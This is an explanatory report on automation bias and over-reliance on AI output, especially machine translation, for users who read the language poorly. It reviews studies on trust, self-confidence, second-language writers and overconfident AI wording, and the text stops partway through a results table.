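# Automation bias when users cannot read the language well: checking AI output and machine translation

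## What automation bias is, and why translation is hard to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers named it in the 1990s after watching pilots in simulated flights, and have since found it in medicine and other work where people make decisions with advice from software. In this report, machine translation means translation by any software, whether a dedicated system or a general language model. It is hard to check because the person deciding whether to accept the translation often cannot read one of the two texts.

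Suppose a city water department has to warn residents about contamination. An official who reads only English enters "Do not drink the tap water before Friday" into a translation tool. A correct Spanish version would be "No beba el agua del grifo antes del viernes". The tool leaves out "No" and returns "Beba el agua del grifo antes del viernes", which tells people to drink the water before Friday. The sentence is still grammatical and mentions the right noun and day. It looks like Spanish to the official, who sends it out.

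That example is invented, but similar errors do happen. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which Khoong and colleagues put emergency-department discharge instructions through Google Translate. Most of the output was acceptable, but an instruction to hold (stop taking) kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to the kidney doctor was translated into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it until then. A mistake like this, which could change a decision or cause harm, is called a critical error.

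Whether the water official showed automation bias depends on what the term covers. The official accepted wrong output without checking it. But someone who reads only English cannot check a Spanish sentence by looking at it more closely, and it seems odd to call a person biased for not doing something they couldn't do.

### Two kinds of error

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues say automation bias occurs when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring). It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong output, as the water official did, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not point to it. For example, a translation tool might drop a sentence from a tenant's letter, or pick one meaning of an ambiguous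 phrase, without showing a warning. A caseworker who assumes the translation is sound because no warning appeared has made an omission error.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 undergraduates on a simulated flying task. The students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none.

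The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the group without it. An aid can therefore be worth having on average and still do harm when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same tradeoff in a medical setting, where correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

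Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, while appropriate reliance is accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use "over-reliance" almost interchangeably with "over-trust", which implies that excessive trust is the cause. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, had already objected to building a cause into the term. They had studied radiologists reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, and found that it raised some readers' errors on some cases even though readers reported mistrusting it. Time pressure, or the work of explaining away false prompts, could produce the same misses as complacency. It seems safer to use "over-reliance" only for the behaviour and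 to argue about causes separately. Researchers also measure reliance in different ways, such as how often people use a device or how often they catch its failures, so percentages from different experiments are rarely directly comparable.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The idea that reliance on automation has at least two sources predates current AI. In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave each of three controllers on automatic or operate it by hand, and they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Faults lowered trust, and the effect spread over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing preference accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the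 variance in how much people used the automation. Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised the dissertation, published the work in 1994. Its rule of thumb, still in use, is that people tend to hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to keep it when the reverse is true.

Lee and See's later review, *Trust in automation*, explains this by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Other factors, including workload and self-confidence, affect whether trust leads to reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested people on managing a warehouse and on spotting hostile ships, and again found that higher trust and lower self-confidence went with more use of the automation. Patton's review of earlier studies also found that trust and dependence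 correlate too weakly for either to be used as a measure of the other.

It is less clear how much of this applies to translation. A plant operator who distrusted the pump controller could run the pump manually, but the water official cannot take over the translation. The official presumably has no confidence in writing Spanish unaided, and is right not to. A rule about weighing trust against self-confidence therefore predicts near-total reliance without identifying any mistake in the weighing.

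"Confidence" can also mean two different things here, and both differ from skill. Self-confidence is how sure a person is of being able to do the task without AI, while skill is how well they would actually do it. Confidence in evaluation is how sure they are of being able to judge what the AI produces. These three often differ, and a survey of 319 workers who use generative AI asked about the two kinds of confidence separately. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 US clinicians, including a surgeon who used Google Translate to confirm a Spanish word that had not come up with a patient recently. The surgeon could tell whether the Spanish was right on seeing it, but could not do so for other languages and did not use the tool for them. A person can therefore need help to produce a sentence and still be a good judge of it. Someone with a year of school Spanish, on the other hand, may wrongly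 feel able to judge a legal notice.

### Three reasons output goes unchecked

Three officials could each send the faulty water notice for a different reason. The first reads Spanish well but doesn't check the translation because the tool has been right for months. The second reads Spanish equally well and thinks the sentence seems off, but concludes that the software must be right because they only learned the language at school. The third reads no Spanish. In all three cases, a log of the tool's use would show that text went in, a translation came out, and nobody edited it.

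The first official deferred to the output out of trust, and the second out of self-doubt. Both showed automation bias in the strict sense, because they could read the Spanish and gave their own reading too little weight. The standard definitions require that the user had other information and neglected it. Skitka describes a commission error as following an automated directive "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", and the students in the flying task had accurate gauges in front of them. The official who reads no Spanish had no such information, so the definitions do not cover that case. Sending out a text that nobody has read may well be a bad decision, and a department that makes it routine deserves criticism, but that official could not have caught the missing "no" by being more vigilant.

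The line between automation bias and having no way to check is not always sharp, because whether a check is available depends partly on the time and effort it takes. If a Spanish-speaking colleague sits in the next room, an official who reads no Spanish does have a check, and skipping it out of faith in the tool is ordinary automation bias. The situation is different for a physician interviewed by Deng and colleagues, who described turning to Google Translate for rarer languages at six in the morning, after fifteen minutes on hold for an interpreter. Deferring to the machine out of self-doubt is also a bias only when the person could in fact have judged the output. If the doubt is accurate, deferring may be the sensible choice.

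People who cannot check a tool's output can also come to trust it over time. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work which found that the harder it is to verify that automation is working, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. A plausible reason is that people lose trust when they see faults, as operators did in the pasteurisation plant. An official who sends notices in a language they cannot read does not see the tool's faults, so they have little reason to revise their opinion of it unless a resident complains.

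The reasons call for different responses. Warning people that the software makes mistakes addresses trust. The warning could reduce or increase self-doubt, depending on whether it persuades people that their own reading has value. A person who cannot read the language cannot act on the warning, except perhaps by stopping to find somebody who can.

### Fluency, adequacy and the direction of the text

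Translators and engineers judge a translation by its fluency and adequacy. Fluency is how well it reads in the target language, the language of the translation. Adequacy is how much of the meaning it keeps from the source language, the language of the original. For example, "Beba el agua del grifo antes del viernes" ("Drink the tap water before Friday") is fluent Spanish, but if the original said "Do not drink the tap water before Friday", its adequacy is very poor because it reverses the warning.

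A reader can judge a translation's fluency without the source text but needs both texts to judge its adequacy. With older systems, clumsy wording was sometimes a sign that the meaning was wrong, but modern systems produce fluent sentences whether or not they preserve the meaning. Deng and colleagues point to research in which fluent but inadequate translations did not reduce people's trust, and Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, warn that fluency can make a translation seem reliable when it is not. A lost negation is among the hardest errors to notice from the translation alone, because the sentence is usually just as well formed without it.

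Officials can check different things depending on whether a text is incoming or outgoing. Incoming text, such as an applicant's letter or a message on a phone, is in a language the official cannot read. The official can tell whether the English translation is fluent, makes sense and fits the other facts in the file, but a translation that drops a sentence or reverses its meaning may pass all of those tests. Fluency influences the official directly here, because it is the only quality of the translation the official can see.

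Outgoing text, like the water notice, is in a language the official cannot read. The official knows what the original says but cannot judge the translation's fluency or adequacy, and can compare little beyond numerals, names and perhaps the number of paragraphs. Recipients are now the ones likely to be swayed by fluency, because they get a well-formed official notice, have usually not seen the English, and have no particular reason to doubt it. Partial substitutes for reading the language include back-translation, which turns the output back into English, and quality estimation, in which software predicts how good a translation is.

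Translation errors are a little easier to catch in conversation because the speaker can see how the listener responds, which isn't possible with a printed notice. Some of the clinicians watched patients' faces or asked them to repeat the plan back. The patient's answer usually comes back through the same translation tool, but a badly confused answer still suggests that something went wrong.

### How good the translations are now

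Machine translation systems are very good for widely used languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly contest, in which professional annotators scored systems on deliberately difficult texts. Human translations reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the leading models. Systems still had trouble with non-standard input and specialist terms, both common in official correspondence.

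Translation of less widely used languages has caught up faster than one might expect, at least with the strongest models. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) used language models to score many systems out of 100 on translation between English and two groups of languages.

| System | Main set (33 languages) | Lower-resource set (64 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
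| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model | 84.9 | 59.1 |

The choice of tool therefore matters much more for the second group of languages than for the first, and an official who pastes text into whatever is at hand may not know which row applies. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that Google Translate, another familiar option, scored 68.2 on the 2026 contest's texts, against 83.6 for their own model. The two scored level on an older test set with a different automatic measure.

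A model with a high average score can still make errors of meaning. The Tencent team examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found an omission or an addition in 21.2% of them. The new model cuts that share by 74%, to about one translation in eighteen.

All scores for low-resource languages need some caution. In *Hy-MT3*, two automatic judging methods gave GPT-6.1-Sol scores of 92 and 72 for translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. The Cohere team behind North Small Translate found that training against a language-model judge made translation worse in a few low-resource languages, and attributed this to the judge's weakness in those languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement among human judges also drops sharply for low-resource language pairs.

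## Self-confidence and critical thinking: a survey of 319 workers

An official with a translation on the screen probably doesn't know the tool's benchmark score. How closely the official checks the output will depend partly on an impression of the tool and partly on an impression of their own ability. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked workers about both. (The first author is Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Lee of the pasteurisation plant. The other six work at Microsoft Research.)

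The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and accepted only those who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. They dropped 14 of the 333 respondents for careless written answers. The remaining 319 spent an average of 43 minutes on the survey and received £10 each. About 72% were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. They lived in many countries, but all had to be fluent in English.

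Each participant described three real tasks, ideally one where the AI created something, one where it supplied information and one where it gave advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers kept 936 examples. For instance, a nurse had used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, and a pharmacist had used it for the professional-development records that pharmacists submit for review.

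For each task, participants rated their confidence from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (extremely confident) in three things: their own ability to do the task without AI, the AI's ability to do it, and their ability to evaluate the AI's output "in the course of your normal work", given the time they had. These ratings roughly match the three explanations of unchecked output. Confidence in the AI is a kind of trust, and people's low confidence in their own ability is self-doubt. Confidence in evaluating the output is closest to having a means of checking, although it measures only whether people believe they have one.

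Participants also answered yes or no to whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" when doing that task with AI. The researchers had first illustrated the term with cases such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. Participants answered yes for 555 of the 936 examples (59%).

### The size of the effects

Lee and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to 930 of the examples. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with each factor when the others stay the same. The mixed-effects part gives every participant a separate baseline, because three answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Leaving out age, gender, occupation and type of task, the model is:

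log-odds of "yes" = person's baseline − 0.69 × confidence in AI + 0.26 × self-confidence + 0.31 × confidence in evaluation + 0.52 × tendency to reflect − 0.01 × general trust in AI

Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when the factor increases by one unit.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
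| Self-confidence, per point | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in evaluation, per point | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work, per standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 | below 0.001 |
| General trust in generative AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.967 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a worker has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the worker's self-confidence were two points lower and everything else the same, the odds would be 0.89 to 1 and the chance about 47%. If confidence in evaluation were also two points lower, the chance would be about 32%. A two-point rise in confidence in the AI alone would lower the chance from 60% to about 27%, a larger drop than the other two changes combined.

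Confidence in the AI has the strongest link of the three ratings, while self-confidence and confidence in evaluation have fairly weak ones. But somebody working in a language they know badly might well differ from a fluent colleague on all three. If self-confidence and confidence in evaluation were each two points lower and confidence in the AI two points higher, the chance under the model would be about 11%. The published results don't show how often the ratings differ together in this way.

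General trust in AI made no detectable difference (−0.01) once the model included confidence in the AI for the specific task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task-level rating already captured whatever general trust would have explained. That seems right, and the result is not evidence that general trust is harmless.

### What people wrote about not checking

The written answers suggest reasons for the coefficients. For 83 of the 319 participants, trust in the AI or reliance on it discouraged critical thinking. In the same passage, Lee and colleagues describe participants who doubted themselves. P101 did not feel able to verify grammar, and P204 did not feel able to write a legal letter. The researchers say this self-doubt led people to accept the AI's output by default, much like the official who reads Spanish but assumes the software must know better. They had no separate coding category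 for self-doubt, so we can't tell how many participants trusted the AI and how many doubted themselves.

P101 did not defer to ChatGPT on everything, though. He reported to a younger supervisor from a different ethnic background, and when he prepared emails with it he thought carefully about hierarchy, age and respect for Chinese festivals. A user can accept the grammar of a message without checking it and still worry about how the recipient will react.

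Fifty-eight participants named barriers to checking the AI's output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. P290, who gave translation and maths problems as examples, wrote that when you don't know the topic "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer". Telling P290 to be more sceptical or more self-confident would not help much.

Seventy-two participants had trouble improving the output even when they could see it fell short. P239 wrote a document with ChatGPT's help that her colleagues criticised, and she was not sure how she could have improved it. Elsewhere in the survey, she said that with AI she could be sure of her spelling and did not need to "second guess" herself. Nineteen participants made comments like this about areas where they thought the AI made few mistakes and was stronger than they were, such as spelling or grammar in a language that was not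 their first.

Some of the reasons had nothing to do with confidence. Forty-four participants lacked time, 55 thought the task too trivial, and 11 thought checking was not their job. One of those 11 wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team, which is sensible if those colleagues know they are expected to do it.

### What the survey leaves open

"Critical thinking" in this survey is broader than checking the output. Thirty participants described it as writing or revising their prompts, so someone could truthfully report critical thinking after working on a prompt and accepting the result unread. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that participants sometimes confused thinking less with finding the work easier. In separate questions, participants reported whether AI changed the effort of six mental activities. They reported less effort for comprehension,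 which includes translating, in 79% of the examples where it applied, and for evaluation in 55%. They may have reported less effort because the AI helped them think or because they stopped thinking.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Low confidence in an AI may lead people to check its work, but finding errors will also lower their confidence in it, and either process would produce a negative coefficient. In the printed questionnaire, the confidence ratings come after the question about critical thinking, so people who had just reported not thinking critically may have rated the AI more highly to justify that. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation.

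The survey's main limitation here is that it didn't measure participants' skill or the accuracy of what they accepted. People who are confident at a task are often better at it, and their knowledge, more than their confidence, may be what leads them to check the output. If so, simply encouraging people to be more confident would achieve nothing. We also don't know whether the people who reported thinking critically caught more errors. And because participants had to be fluent in English, the survey largely excluded people for whom language is the main obstacle.

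### Experiments on checking AI output

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered visual puzzles, rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting it by 0.58, a steeper slope than the survey's for self-confidence. The analysis was exploratory, and confidence in a single answer is more specific than confidence in one's ability at a task. Still, it suggests that the link between self-doubt and deference appears in people's behaviour as well as in their survey answers.

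Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested a task closer to office work. (Rintel and Tankelevitch also worked on the survey.) They asked 200 people in the US to plan four events, such as a team-building retreat. Participants could request a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. The less confident people were in their own planning, the more often they requested the AI's plan and the more closely they copied it. In an example of omission error, only 15% of the plans by people who had requested the AI's plan contained the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who had not.

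People who ask for help may differ from people who don't, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 300 participants and randomly assigned who received the AI's plan. This time they removed three steps from the plan. People who received it included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone, so seeing the AI's text did make people overlook things. More confident participants included more of the missing steps, but the same was true among people who had no AI text to check. The confident participants were therefore probably better planners rather than more careful checkers, which would not support the survey's finding. In the first experiment, self-confidence made no difference to whether people included the missing step, but so few did that an effect would have been hard to see.

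In the second experiment, receiving AI advice also slightly raised people's confidence in their own planning. The survey's participants rated their confidence after they had used the tools, so using them may have raised those ratings too.

A person can also notice an error and leave it because fixing it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had made up the AI's suggestions to control the errors. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

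Having to type a correction made people mark fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who didn't have to type corrections, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. These results therefore don't show that asking reviewers for corrections makes review worse overall. It does seem to make reviewers more reluctant to object, and correcting a sentence in a foreign language takes much more work than typing a number.

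Some participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, which fits the large coefficient for confidence in AI in Lee and colleagues' survey. However, the experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, and more than half the participants had not taken the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues also did not measure self-confidence, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about self-doubt.

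The experiment is more informative about whether people are able to check for errors. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that were simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though every screen included a summary of the rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. The experiment had only ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few items, but the gap is large. People who read a little of a foreign language are in the same position as these participants, with the evidence in front of them but often unable to use it.

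### Overestimating oneself

Self-doubt may make people defer, but too much confidence also causes errors, so an office should not simply build up its staff's confidence. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four questions in every six. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the real scores.

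| First set of questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves used the AI's help less and did worse. Yet they were also the group most likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

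The researchers formed these groups by subtracting each person's real score from their estimate, so anyone who happened to score badly was more likely to count as an overestimator, whatever they thought of themselves. Some of the gap in scores therefore results from this calculation. The estimates also covered answers given with the AI's help, so they don't strictly measure self-confidence.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Afterwards, these participants estimated their own performance more accurately. But those who had underestimated themselves went from 73% correct before the tutorial to 55% after it, and kept far fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that learning how well they had done made these people wrongly believe they were better than the AI. Part of the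 drop was probably chance, since people who score unusually well on six questions tend to do worse on the next six. Even so, there was no evidence that correcting people's low opinion of themselves improves their use of AI.

Using AI can distort people's view of how well they are doing. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), describes two experiments led by Aalto University in which about 500 people answered questions from the US law-school admission test. The half who used ChatGPT did better than the others but overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated the most. Most of the ChatGPT users sent only one prompt per question and did not check the answer. Daniela da Silva Fernandes and Robin Welsch, two of the researchers, think current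 tools give people too little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Judging one's own ability accurately seems to help, whether that means more confidence or less. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people whose self-confidence matched their ability relied on AI more sensibly. It also describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would be a particular worry for anyone who judges a translation by how well it reads.

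### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting AI output without much thought can be the right decision. If an AI is right more often than its user, and the user cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, accepting all of them gives the best expected score. Participants in the study by He and colleagues averaged 56.9% across both sets of questions, but would have scored 66.7% if they had copied the AI every time. In the second experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people with the AI's plan left out more of the steps that the researchers had removed, but their plans covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. P101 may well have been right that ChatGPT's grammar was better than his own.

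Checking can also make a translation worse. Suppose a tool translates 95 sentences out of 100 correctly. A reviewer with weak Spanish fixes three of the five errors but introduces mistakes into six correct sentences, which leaves 92 correct. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment also rejected more correct figures than other participants did. They still did better overall, in a test where four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a tool that is nearly always right, the same habit would catch fewer errors and reject more correct output.

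This is a good argument against treating every unedited output as a failure, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in translation. One is that all errors matter equally. If one of the reviewer's three fixes restored a missing "not" in a safety warning, and the six spoiled sentences were merely clumsy, the review was worth doing even though it reduced the number of correct sentences. Another is that the user must either accept the output or replace it with their own attempt. A reviewer who doubts a sentence can ask a colleague who reads the language, or hold the notice back, even if they don't know the right answer.

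The user also needs some reason to believe that the AI is better at this language and this kind of text. P101 could read English and had presumably seen ChatGPT handle it well. A person who reads no Somali has no such experience of Somali output, and good results in Spanish are a poor guide to results in Somali. Deferring to the AI may still be the best choice available, but the person then has to rely on someone else's testing of the tool.

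Always accepting a tool's output is not appropriate reliance, even when it gives the best score. Someone who accepts everything from a tool that is 95% accurate will be right 95% of the time and will catch none of its errors. That may be fine for the individual, who could do no better alone, but it is a problem for an employer that has listed that person as the human check on the tool, because the output would have been the same without them.

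## People using generative AI in a second language

The survey of 319 workers included only fluent English speakers, so it can't show how people check AI text in a language they know less well. People who write in a second language fall between the official who reads Spanish and the one who doesn't. They can usually understand the AI's text, but perhaps not well enough to notice what is wrong with it. If knowing a language less well makes people accept AI suggestions uncritically, less proficient writers should accept more suggestions than proficient ones, and in particular more bad ones.

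### Do weaker writers accept more?

Mujeeb and colleagues (2026) studied 156 students in Pakistan, 35% of whom reported accepting AI suggestions on their academic English without evaluating them. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) cite this figure in *Think Before You Accept*, which also reports their own experiment at Cornell University in the US. In one group there, students had to accept or reject eight AI suggestions one at a time, and 31% accepted all eight. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is self-reported and the second measures behavior in a single task. The 35% figure also doesn't show that language is the cause, because there are no fluent speakers to compare it with.

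For *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing*, Du and Chen (2026) recorded the screens of eight students at a private language institute in China as they revised English essays with ChatGPT. They then played the recordings back and asked the students about their decisions. One student, Sara, said she had paid for a premium subscription and clicked "accept, accept" for everything. She called the process meaningless because she would make the same mistakes in her next essay. Tao and colleagues attribute this habit to "students" in general, but the quotation comes only from Sara. She accepted 24 of her 26 suggestions. Together, the eight students accepted 246 suggestions and rejected 70, an acceptance rate of 78%.

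All eight writers had upper-intermediate or advanced English, so the study included no weak writers. The counts also don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so accepting most of the suggestions may have been sensible.

The students accepted 87% of suggestions on higher-order matters, such as argument and organisation, and 71% of those on lower-order matters, such as grammar and phrasing. They may have found it easier to dispute a suggestion when they could check it against a rule or an example. One student, for instance, refused to replace a dash with a colon because the sample essays on an official website used dashes. The evidence is weak, because there were only eight students and about half of the gap comes from one who accepted all 25 higher-order suggestions and rejected 14 of the 20 lower-order ones.

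Learners can also use too little of the help they get. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* cites studies in which learners adopted only about half of the suggestions from automated systems. In one, by Koltovskaia, students corrected about 57% of the errors that the grammar checker Grammarly flagged. Some of the remaining flags may have been wrong, but the students probably also left real mistakes uncorrected.

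*Navigating AI feedback in translation training* (Chen and Lou, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Chen and Lou asked 78 translation students at two Chinese universities to translate six short texts from Chinese into English. ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, commented on each sentence and suggested changes. For each sentence, the students answered yes or no to whether the feedback would improve their translation, and gave a reason. Chen and Lou counted a yes as accepting the feedback and a no as rejecting it. They then grouped the students by their grade in a core translation course.

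| Course grade | Undergraduates' acceptance | Postgraduates' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52.3% | 45.7% |
| B+ | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| B | 78.1% | 72.9% |

This pattern could mean that weaker English led students to accept more suggestions, or that the weaker students needed more correction. Chen and Lou say the A students made fewer clear errors, so more of the suggestions they received were about style. A student who drops a plural "-s" and accepts the correction is relying on the AI appropriately. The table can't show that the B students were less critical, because it doesn't record how many suggestions were wrong or who accepted those.

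A translation grade measures more than English. Students with higher grades were also much more sceptical of AI before they started (a correlation of −0.82 between grade and favourable attitude), so it is hard to say whether skill or scepticism explains the results. Chen and Lou treat the two as separate influences, but with a correlation that strong, 78 students are too few to separate them convincingly. The acceptance rates are also slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives an overall rate of 68.2%, while the rates for the groups and for the six texts both average about 65%.

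One student, who had guessed at an idiom, thought of ChatGPT's version, "It probably knows better than me". P101 described similar self-doubt in the survey of workers, and this student may well have been right. But doubt could also lead students to reject changes. Another student turned down a change to a legal sentence because they did not fully understand the new phrasing. A third explained that a mistake made by sticking to the source would be easier to defend than one copied from GPT. The acceptance rate was 54% for the legal text and 82% for the technical one. This suggests that people who are unsure of their English don't always defer to the machine, and may become more cautious when they can see that a mistake would matter.

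The link between weak language skills and uncritical acceptance is plausible, and Chen and Lou's results fit it, but it remains unproven because none of these studies tested it properly. A proper test would measure participants' reading ability, give everyone the same set of right and wrong suggestions, and compare how well stronger and weaker readers told the right ones from the wrong ones.

### How a change of meaning gets past a learner

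One of Du and Chen's examples shows how a competent learner can miss a change in meaning. A student had written that high pay would provide a better life for the family, including "nice birthday presents". ChatGPT flagged "nice" as vague and informal and suggested "thoughtful birthday gifts". The student's only comment was "Accepted".

The objection was fair, and the student could recognise it as a familiar rule of academic style. The new phrase was grammatical, used ordinary words and sounded more formal, so it passed every check a learner is likely to make. But the sentence was about what money can buy, and thoughtful presents are less likely than nice ones to cost money, so the new wording slightly weakens the argument. To notice this, a reader has to know that "thoughtful" is praise for the giver's care more than for the quality of the present, and compare that with the point of the sentence.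 The student may have noticed and preferred the new version anyway, but if not, nothing on the screen would have prompted them to check again.

People using AI in a second language can miss a change in the strength of a claim. Suppose a forestry student writes in Chinese that shaded plots had fewer seedlings, and an AI might turn this into "Shade reduced the number of seedlings". The student knows every word and can find nothing wrong with the grammar, but the English sentence now means that shade was the cause.

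Zhao, Chen and Bai (2026), in *Monitoring AI-generated English research texts*, studied this kind of error with 73 agriculture and forestry students in China. Each student used the chatbot Doubao to produce two English paragraphs from the same Chinese source material. The first prompt asked for an academic paragraph. The second also told the chatbot to preserve details such as technical terms, units and the direction of the results. Experts rated the second set of paragraphs 0.86 points higher for faithfulness to the source, on a seven-point scale, and higher by almost the same amount for accuracy of terms. They saw little difference in how well the two sets were organised, so a reader who judged the paragraphs by how smoothly they ran would have had little reason to prefer the more accurate one.

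The students then marked problems in the paragraphs, chose one paragraph and revised it. Those who marked more specific problems or knew more about the subject produced better revisions, while those who trusted AI language more produced worse ones. Students whose overall scores were closer to the experts' did no better once the analysis accounted for the other factors, perhaps because knowing that a paragraph is mediocre doesn't help much if you can't find the phrase that needs changing. The study did not measure English proficiency, so the students who found more problems may just have been better readers of English. All of them also had the source in their first language, while someone who asks an AI to draft an English letter from a few notes has no source that detailed.

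Tone is even harder to check, because there may be no source text to compare it with. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese to learn eight pieces of recent English slang, such as "crash out" and "delulu". Some got an AI definition, explanation or paraphrase, some got a dictionary page, and some got no help. Participants then wrote messages to an imaginary friend, which native speakers rated. Participants also judged whether other people's messages used the slang appropriately.

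Participants wrote better messages with AI explanations than with no help, but no form of help significantly changed how well they judged the other messages. They also tended to rate their own messages as more effective than the native speakers did. All of them considered themselves fluent in English, and slang is an unusually difficult test. Still, people using a second language can evidently be overconfident as well as underconfident.

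### Judging how sure the AI is

A reader also has to interpret the words an AI uses to express certainty, such as "I think" or "definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how people respond to these words in English, French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". For each question, the participant chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later.

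Separately, the researchers gave exam questions to GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models, prompting them to say how sure they were. They counted how often answers with very confident wording were wrong, and multiplied that rate by how often people relied on such wording. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three:

| Language | People relied on confident wording | Confidently worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
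|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

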